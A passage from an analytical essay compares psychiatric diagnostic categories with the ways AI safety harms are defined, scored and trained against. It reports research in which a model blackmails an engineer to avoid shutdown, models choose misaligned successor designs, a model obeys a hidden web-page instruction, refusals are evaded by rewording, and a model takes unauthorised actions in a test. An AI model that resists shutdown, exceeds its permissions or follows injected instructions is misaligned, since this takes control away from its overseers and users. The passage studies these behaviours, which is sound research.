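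Ghaemi and Ruffalo's figure of 95% treats diagnoses that nobody had validated as if research had shown them to be invalid. Kendell and Jablensky are more careful, pointing out that most of the studies needed to find natural boundaries have never been done. But Ghaemi and Ruffalo have a point that the DSM can mislead readers. Aftab, who is friendlier to the roadmap, also complains that the manual makes all its diagnoses look equally well supported, and wants it to report the evidence for each. He would keep the DSM as a "good enough" shared language alongside other systems, but criticises the roadmap for having no section on psychological traits and saying too little about treatment.

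Reactions in Spain were mostly favourable. Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the 'bible' of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026) quotes the psychiatrist Eduard Vieta, who thinks the changes will improve validity and reliability. The psychologist Natalia Martín-María likes the broader assessment but warns that too much emphasis on biomarkers could turn ordinary distress into a medical matter.

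AI incident records could use the plan's layout. For the nurse's wrong dose, an editor could record the children's ward as the setting and "factual error" as the category. The editor could add a more specific cause only if someone found one.

### An argument for the widest meaning

AI researchers disagree about what AI safety covers, whereas psychiatrists at least agree that their manual is about mental disorders. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a very broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on all three of the assistant's bad outputs.

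Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they use from the one that guides what they do. They say that in practice many researchers and organisations treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to AI safety. They attribute this to two narrower conceptions of AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes it a branch of safety engineering, defined by that discipline's methods.

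To choose among the three, they ask what the concept is for, and name two purposes:

- It should explain what unites the research that people already regard as central to AI safety.
- It should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

On the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that both rivals draw arbitrary lines. Much of the field's central work, such as research on how attackers manipulate models, uses present systems and has no special connection to catastrophes. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude such work when it aimed to prevent smaller harms. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. They also see continuity between large and small harms. They say that hate speech and bomb-making instructions produced by models have the same cause, which is the text the models learned from.

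For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and consults experts only for their knowledge of preventing harm. The second does the same but first demotes anything that isn't about future catastrophes, and the third first demotes anything that isn't engineering. They conclude that the first community would probably prevent the most harm, because the other two would pass over some good projects and advice.

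They anticipate the objection that catastrophes would then get less attention. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect other work would prevent more.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broad, but it excludes work on whether anyone has the right to use AI to exercise power over others, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could make life better. They conclude that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

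### What can be said for the narrower meanings

The argument from continuity proves less than it seems to, because a model's correct answers also come from its training text. The aim of preventing harm does unite the field, much as the aim of keeping a garden tidy unites work on weeds, which may share little except that gardeners don't want them.

The comparison of the three communities comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a community that ranked every project correctly by the harm it would prevent could hardly do worse than one with an extra restriction. Real funders have to guess how much harm each project would prevent. Suppose one project would almost certainly save 100 lives by preventing wrong doses, while another would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If the reduction is one in a million, the second project saves one life on average, and if it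 is one in a thousand, it saves a thousand. Perhaps nobody knows which figure is right, but the ranking depends on it.

A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can add that companies already have a commercial reason to respond to everyday harms, because customers complain when, for example, they read a slur. Disasters that have not happened produce no complaints, so a field devoted to them may protect work that would otherwise go unfunded. Preventing disasters may also require different methods. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposed policies do not address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. A manufacturer can recall a faulty toaster, but an AI system that spread to other computers might be impossible to recall. The danger can also arise before release, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real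 systems during a test.

These are good reasons to budget separately for catastrophic risks, but weaker reasons to reserve the word "safety" for those risks, since the budget could be called a catastrophic risk fund.

The Engineering Conception has a different attraction, which is that it sets a standard for how the work is done. Engineers have to identify a hazard, estimate how likely it is to cause harm, and show that a safeguard works. Under the Safety Conception, a project qualifies by its aim, so a vague ethical pledge could count as safety work if its writers meant well. The engineering method can also cover social harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe a 2023 proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to use safety engineering to bring the ethics and safety communities together. Even the philosophical work on power-seeking could count as an early attempt to identify a hazard.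 The Engineering Conception is therefore broader than Harding and Kirk-Giannini make it seem, although it works better as a standard for good research than as a boundary for the field.

Some critics distrust the word "safety". Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that it directs attention to visible failures. If a hiring system rejects a woman for reasons that correlate with her sex, she may never find out, because "safe AI" need not explain its decisions. Harmful systems could then operate under a "veneer of safety". The Safety Conception would cover research to reduce this discrimination, but not work on transparency for its own sake, which is part of what Deepak P. wants.

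### Keeping safety and security apart

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety and security developed as separate disciplines and define even their basic terms inconsistently. They want people who manage AI risks to understand the difference and draw on both. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) takes a similar position and recommends mixed teams that test and monitor systems for accidents and attacks together.

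The difference affects how people estimate risk. Suppose the login script wrongly admits anyone who types one particular string, and an ordinary visitor has a one-in-a-million chance of typing it. With 1,000 logins a day, the shop should expect an accidental failure about once every three years. An attacker who works out the string will use it the same day. So a safety engineer can often work with the average case, but a security engineer has to assume that someone is looking for the worst one.

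Safety and security work can also conflict. A detailed error message helps a customer correct a mistake, but it can show an attacker how the database works. A company with separate safety and security teams needs someone to settle such conflicts, which is an argument for managing the teams jointly even if the two problems have nothing else in common.

### Is safety a property of a model?

All these conceptions leave open what is safe or unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer therefore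 couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites, belong outside the model. They think people treat safety as a property of models partly because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could then test a model, declare it safe and know where its responsibility ended.

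Their argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also say that studying the model makes sense when people rely on it for medical or legal advice, though they doubt whether this counts as AI safety. The wrong dose is an example of this, because it is wrong wherever it is given, even if a pharmacist may catch it. Whether a slur is harmful depends more on context, because a moderator may need a list of slurs to block.

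A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to ruling out any one place for a remedy. Some measures belong in the model, and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. This view seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support it. It is also a reason not to use "safe" as a single grade for a model, because the grade would cover both failures that the model's developer can fix and failures that only an email provider can stop.

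### Refusals and safe completions

If the three failures had a common remedy, the umbrella category would be useful to engineers even without a common cause. The best-known remedy, training a model to refuse, is reasonable for a request for bomb-making instructions, but the nurse and the shopkeeper made legitimate requests. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about doses and gets 20 wrong. Refusing them all would prevent 20 errors but withhold 980 correct answers. Declining only when unsure would work better, but the assistant would have to judge its own knowledge rather than the danger of the request.

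Refusal has limits even with dangerous requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. It had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent, and users can hide their real intent by rewording a request.

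For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions, which depend on the content of the answer. During training, one grader scores how well each answer complies with the safety policy (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

r = h × s

The following invented scores show why multiplying them makes a difference.

| Reply to a risky request | h | s | h × s | Average of h and s |
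|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General advice without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the scores gives the dangerous reply zero, whereas averaging them would rate it almost as high as the refusal. With multiplication, the model scores highest when it helps as far as the policy allows.

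Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to give safe completions with a version trained to refuse but otherwise trained the same way. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer. In a separate test on requests related to illegal activity, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

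The study reports results for four categories of harm: illegal activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. None of them covers factual error, so an answer that gives the wrong dose could get full marks for safety. If the answer was clear and confident and the helpfulness grader didn't notice the mistake, it could get high marks for helpfulness as well.

The table compares remedies for the assistant's failures, including the case in which it obeys an instruction hidden in a web page.

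| Failure | A remedy aimed at it | Effect of training the model to withhold dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | A drug reference to consult; credit for admitting doubt | Little, because the nurse needs an answer |
| Slur | Training on polite replies; a filter on the output | Helps when a user asks for abuse, less when the slur is unprompted |
| Login script | A reminder about security; automatic tests of the code | Little, because the shopkeeper's request is harmless |
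| Hidden instruction | Limits on which files the assistant can open or send | Some, if the assistant recognises the instruction as harmful |

These remedies have little in common except that somebody has to pay for them and check that they work. That is a reason to put one manager in charge of them all, but it is no reason to expect that progress on one failure will help with the others.

### What an average hides

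Psychiatrists have already tried combining unlike things in one number. Clinicians using DSM-IV's Global Assessment of Functioning gave each patient a single score. As Aftab explains, a patient could fall in the same range because of serious symptoms or serious difficulty in daily life. The score alone didn't show which, although one patient might need different medication and the other help keeping a job. DSM-5 dropped the scale, and the planning committee for the next edition wants separate measures of functioning and quality of life.

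A single safety score for an AI model can rise even when the model gets worse in one area. Suppose an update raises a model's score for refusing dangerous requests from 80 to 98 but lowers its accuracy on drug doses from 95% to 85%. The average rises from 87.5 to 91.5, so the developer can report that the model is safer, even though a hospital that switches to the updated model will get three times as many wrong doses.

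The result also depends on the weights. If accuracy counts three times as much as refusal, the old model scores 91.25 and the new one 88.25, so the ranking reverses. A hospital and the operator of a public chatbot could reasonably choose different weights, but readers can't see that choice in a published average. Multiplying the scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the new model would still rank higher. A product only prevents a high score from making up for a score of zero.

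Averaging test scores is harmless when the tests measure the same thing and their random errors cancel out. In the factor analysis of eight safety benchmarks, a single factor fitted badly, which suggests that safety tests don't all measure the same thing.

Even a fairly narrow average can hide a loss. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, safety on openly malicious requests looked about the same under both kinds of training. Among these, the breakdown by category showed a small decline for requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less serious, but without the breakdown nobody would have known to check.

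### Five jobs for one word

The umbrella category is useful in research funding because it lets a fund support work that crosses narrower categories. Experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, trained models on insecure code and found that they praised Nazis, which a team studying only code security might never have looked for. But a fund should not require applicants to adopt its list of harms. Kendell and Jablensky say that funders are rarely justified in insisting on official definitions of disorders that have not been validated. Standard definitions suit clinical trials, but a researcher looking for causes may need to group patients by a single symptom or a test result. Similarly, a researcher studying why models write exploitable code may need to group scripts by where the model learned the flaw.

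A release decision needs both a broad category and specific ones. One person or team needs the authority to stop a release for any serious reason, and a broad category makes it less likely that everyone assumes a problem belongs to another department. But the decision should depend on a separate limit for each kind of failure, so that a high score for politeness can't make up for exploitable code.

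Product filters need the narrowest categories. A filter for slurs can examine words and tone, but checking doses requires a medical reference, and checking scripts requires running them. "Unsafe" is useful here only as a name for the combined result of these checks.

Legal systems already treat the three outputs differently. The overdose could lead to a claim for negligence, the slur to one for harassment or discrimination, and the break-in to one for breach of contract or failure to protect customers' data. Each claim has its own tests of fault and damage, so a finding that the assistant was "unsafe" would not settle any of them. A broad duty on developers to assess risks could still help with harms that nobody has listed yet.

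Lawmakers' use of the word "safety" can also change. Deepak P. notes that the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act mostly referred to the safety of people, while a press release on the December 2023 agreement referred to ensuring that AI is safe. Deepak P. reads this as a loss of attention to people, but the evidence is thin because the same sentence of the press release also mentions fundamental rights.

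The umbrella category is most likely to mislead in public communication, because the audience can't see which tests it covers. A short, familiar word is appealing there, but naming the failures that a company tested for would take only a few more words.

### Two institutes drop "safety"

Governments have had to decide what "safety" covers when setting up public bodies. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine every kind of AI risk, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The institute focused mainly on dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of control over a superintelligent system, but Meyer (2025) reports that it also gave some attention to misinformation and bias.

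In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". "Security" here means protecting the public from criminals and hostile states, which is broader than protecting code from exploitation or models from manipulation by attackers. The slur falls outside this remit, at least as a matter of bias, and the wrong dose has no obvious place in it.

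Officials denied that much had changed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and Fortune (2025) reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics of the change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Both sides could be partly right. If the government institute had done little work on bias, its daily work would hardly change, but the public would lose a commitment it could have held the institute to.

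The institute's new name doesn't describe all of its work either. In the institute's own test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that involved no criminals or hostile states, and by Khlaaf's definitions these were a safety problem.

The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the American counterpart in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured, among other things, how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The centre's remit therefore included false statements that served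 a foreign government, but it would not include the nurse's wrong dose.

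## How categories change what they sort

If an institute stops testing for bias, developers have one less reason to reduce it, and later models may be more biased. A list of harms can therefore change the models it describes. Psychiatrists have a similar problem, because patients may change in response to knowing their diagnoses.

### Seventeen personalities

Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, and his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* gives multiple personality as an example. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, and more and more unhappy people started to show the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became part of the standard description of the disorder, and therapists tried to bring out more of them. Psychiatrists also decided that the cause was childhood sexual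 abuse that the patient had repressed, and patients then recovered memories of it.

The experts later renamed the diagnosis "dissociative identity disorder" and stopped expecting a set of quite distinct personalities. Patients then stopped having them.

Hacking separates two claims about such cases. The first is that nobody had multiple personalities in 1955 and many people did in 1985. The second is that multiple personality was not a way to be a person in 1955, because nobody understood their own life or dealt with their family and employer in those terms. He accepts both claims for multiple personality but only the second for high-functioning autism, since people with those traits existed long before the label. A category can therefore change how people live without having created their condition.

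### Marijuana in the wardrobe

Cooper disputes Hacking's view that looping sets kinds of people apart from natural kinds, pointing out that plants and animals also change because of how people classify them. When marijuana became illegal, growers moved it into attics and wardrobes, which changed how the plants looked. Farmers have reshaped sheep and pigs by breeding from the winners of "Best in Show".

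Hacking answers that people, unlike plants, change because they are aware of the classification. Cooper accepts the difference but doubts that it matters, since only bacteria respond to antibiotics and nobody concludes that there are no natural kinds of bacteria. If kinds of people changed unusually fast, they could still be natural kinds, though less useful ones.

Cooper also distinguishes a real change in something from a change in how people see it. The first Miss World looks rather plump in old photographs by today's standards, but only the standards have changed. By contrast, when patients with animal personalities appeared on American chat shows, other patients started barking. Similarly, if an AI company widens its definition of hate speech, it will log more hateful replies from an unchanged model. If it then trains the model on the new definition, the model itself changes.

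Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, agrees that labels change people but argues that looping also requires many people to change in the same way, so that experts have to revise the category. An HIV diagnosis can leave someone stressed or stigmatised, but the virus stays the same and the same drugs work. Tsou thinks schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are similarly stable. Depression is a mixed case. A large study found a common core of symptoms across cultures, but Chinese patients more often report headaches and dizziness, while Western patients more often report guilt.

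HIV is Tsou's strongest example because doctors can test for the virus. Tsou also cites evidence of unusual brain chemistry in schizophrenia, but doctors have no routine biological test for the disorder, so its stability is harder to demonstrate.

### A diagnosis removed

*Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?* (Veldmeijer and van Os, 2026) describes diagnosis as a potential "identity intervention". Lars Veldmeijer writes as a former patient and Jim van Os as a psychiatrist. Veldmeijer sought help during the COVID-19 pandemic for persistent stress and anxiety caused by isolation. A clinician suggested autism, and a long assessment confirmed it.

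The diagnosis was a relief at first, but Veldmeijer began to avoid teaching, received visitors only by arrangement, and could enjoy a day out in a city only with regular breaks in a hotel room. Veldmeijer had become unwell for lack of company but was now organising life to have less of it. After about half a year, Veldmeijer needed more care than before and had the diagnosis removed. Van Os adds that such changes are hard to recognise as a problem in the clinic, where they look like sensible self-management.

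One person's story can't show what would have happened without the diagnosis. The diagnosis may also have been wrong, which is a different problem from a correct diagnosis that does harm. This was not yet looping in Tsou's sense, because the criteria for autism did not change. Veldmeijer and van Os think such experiences may eventually alter the criteria, and they criticise the plan for the next DSM because it ignores this possibility.

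### Research by diagnosis

Categories can also limit what researchers find. Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, recalls that when he directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, the DSM had become an "unintended epistemic prison". Most investigators knew that its categories were provisional, but grant review panels and journal editors almost always required DSM criteria. Reification therefore didn't depend on anybody believing that the categories were real.

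Many genetics groups had only enough funding to collect the information needed for a DSM diagnosis. Major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis may share just one. If a study records the diagnosis but not the symptoms, nobody can later regroup the patients to see whether another division fits their genes better.

The same thing happened with drugs. Much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia comes from problems with memory and reasoning, which the DSM-IV criteria left out. The US Food and Drug Administration held that it could not, on its own, accept these problems as a target for new drugs. This changed only after a series of special meetings between officials, academics and companies.

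According to Hyman's *Psychiatric diagnosis*, the institute's later move away from DSM categories had an immediate benefit, because researchers now had to describe exactly whom they studied instead of just naming a disorder. AI companies could similarly log the full conversation and the model version. People could then try to sort the replies by cause later, which they can't do if the log records only that a reply was "hate".

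### Models that learn from text about AI

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can take part in a loop as a person does. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, argues that it can, both as the thing classified and as a classifier. *Making up a mimic* argues that AI tools are indifferent to how people classify them, and that their design only makes them seem otherwise. But classification can change a thing that isn't aware of it, as happened with marijuana. A model can change more directly, because developers train it on text, some of which is about AI.

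*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this route by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

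The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations not covered |
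|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could just mean that the model was closer to guessing. Guessing can't explain the fall to 9%. Memorised answers can't fully explain it either, because the score fell just as sharply in situations the documents didn't cover.

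The effect weakened but persisted after all four models had the same further training as assistants. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so the gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply take on the behaviour described in their training text. Training on text about aligned AI also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. The models were small, and they chose between two written options, which is very different from acting.

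Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar effect at Anthropic. In one test, a model learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Further training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The training used documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, and stories that portrayed admirable AI but were not about blackmail.

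The researchers used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail test, so the models could not have read about it. If later models read about a test and change their behaviour in it, the developer will need a new test, which would be looping in Tsou's full sense.

Descriptions of AI can therefore change AI. But these documents described good and bad conduct in general, not categories of harm. To test whether the categories matter, researchers could give one model documents that describe slurs and exploitable code as the same kind of failing, and another model documents that describe them as unrelated.

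### Training to a list

The second route is more deliberate. Suppose a company treats hate speech as its own category. One team writes a policy for it, and a contractor collects examples. Engineers use the examples to train a filter and the model, then test both on similar ones. Another team handles exploitable code, with its own examples, tests and deadlines. After a few years, the two failures may depend on different things in the model because different people have worked on them.

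There is little direct evidence that this happens with broad categories of harm. The clearest demonstration is an artificial one in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), which trained models to begin each refusal with a marker for its category. Suppressing one category's marker then made it possible to control how often the model refused that type of request. Khindkar and Povarova mention later work that trained a model with such markers and then found a separable internal direction for each category. Labels can evidently help create divisions inside a model, but these markers were added for that purpose, and ordinary safety training needn't include them.

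Kutasov and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary practice. They regarded blackmail in their test as a sign of a much broader fault. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, its average rate of misconduct in three such tests fell from 22% to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

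Before the training, a low blackmail rate could have indicated good behaviour elsewhere. Training to that one item on the list made it less projectible, so a low rate no longer indicated this. Training does not have to have this effect. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user about an ethical dilemma improved the test result just as much, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and also led to better results in an audit.

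Gaps in training data can create divisions that nobody planned. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour used conversations without software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this largely explains why the models behaved worse when they acted as agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the models didn't need them.

None of these experiments covers the wrong dose, the slur or the login script, and no one seems to have trained two copies of a model on different harm taxonomies and checked whether their failures group differently.

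### A list can hide a common cause or imitate one

This possibility complicates every study that finds categories in finished models. Suppose slurs and exploitable code both come from a general fault G, which is stronger in some models than in others. Developers then work on the two failures separately, and the results of that work, E, differ from model to model. If the two lines of work are unrelated to each other and to G, and their results vary equally, the correlation between the two failure rates is

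r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance. If the developers' work varies as much as the fault, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. If it varies four times as much, the correlation is 0.2, and a factor analysis could easily put the failures under separate factors although they began with the same cause.

Developers can also make unrelated failures correlate if some work through the whole list under an umbrella category and others skip most of it. The category would then look real in the statistics because companies manage it as one thing.

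Studies of model internals have the same difficulty. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the directions for eleven kinds of refusal were related but distinct, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, and that the different kinds share a core of features. The distinct directions might come from training on separate sets of examples, and the shared core from teaching the model to decline in every case.

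Researchers can partly check this by looking at a model before its safety training. A division that already exists at that stage can't come from the developer's list of harms, but it could still come from other people's lists, since the web contains many content policies and articles about hate speech. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one on a list that groups hate with defamation and the other on a list that groups hate with harassment. A division that appeared in both copies would be a better candidate for a natural kind.

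Fine-tuning experiments are less exposed to this problem because they compare copies of the same model, but the original model has usually had safety training too. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o to write exploitable code also led it to praise Nazis. These two harms usually fall under separate categories, so the separation can't have created the link between them, but earlier safety training against both at once might have.

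### Found or made

For many predictions it doesn't matter whether a category existed before anyone listed it. Breeders made the Labrador by selecting dogs to fit a standard, but buyers can predict a good deal about a Labrador puppy. Similarly, if all the large developers train against slurs as a single category, a hospital that tests an assistant on fifty slurs can reasonably expect similar results on others.

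The difference matters once people leave the setting where the category was created. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) treats Hacking's human kinds as hybrids of a "base kind" and a social status. Parker and Rupert explain in *The BJPS Popper Prize 2020* that researchers who don't know how much each part contributes may, for example, look for biological causes of behaviour that comes from gender roles.

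"Hate speech" in a model could be a hybrid of this kind. The base would be what the model learned from abusive text, and the equivalent of a social status would be the special treatment developers give to anything under that heading. A researcher looking for the mechanism behind hate speech might then find the effects of a content policy. Predictions based on that finding could also fail for a model from a company with a different list of harms, or for a copy that a customer had retrained.

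A category that depends on a practice lasts only as long as the practice. For example, a boundary between hate and harassment could disappear when a company merges the teams that handle them. Models' vulnerability to hidden instructions, by contrast, doesn't depend on its name in the lists.
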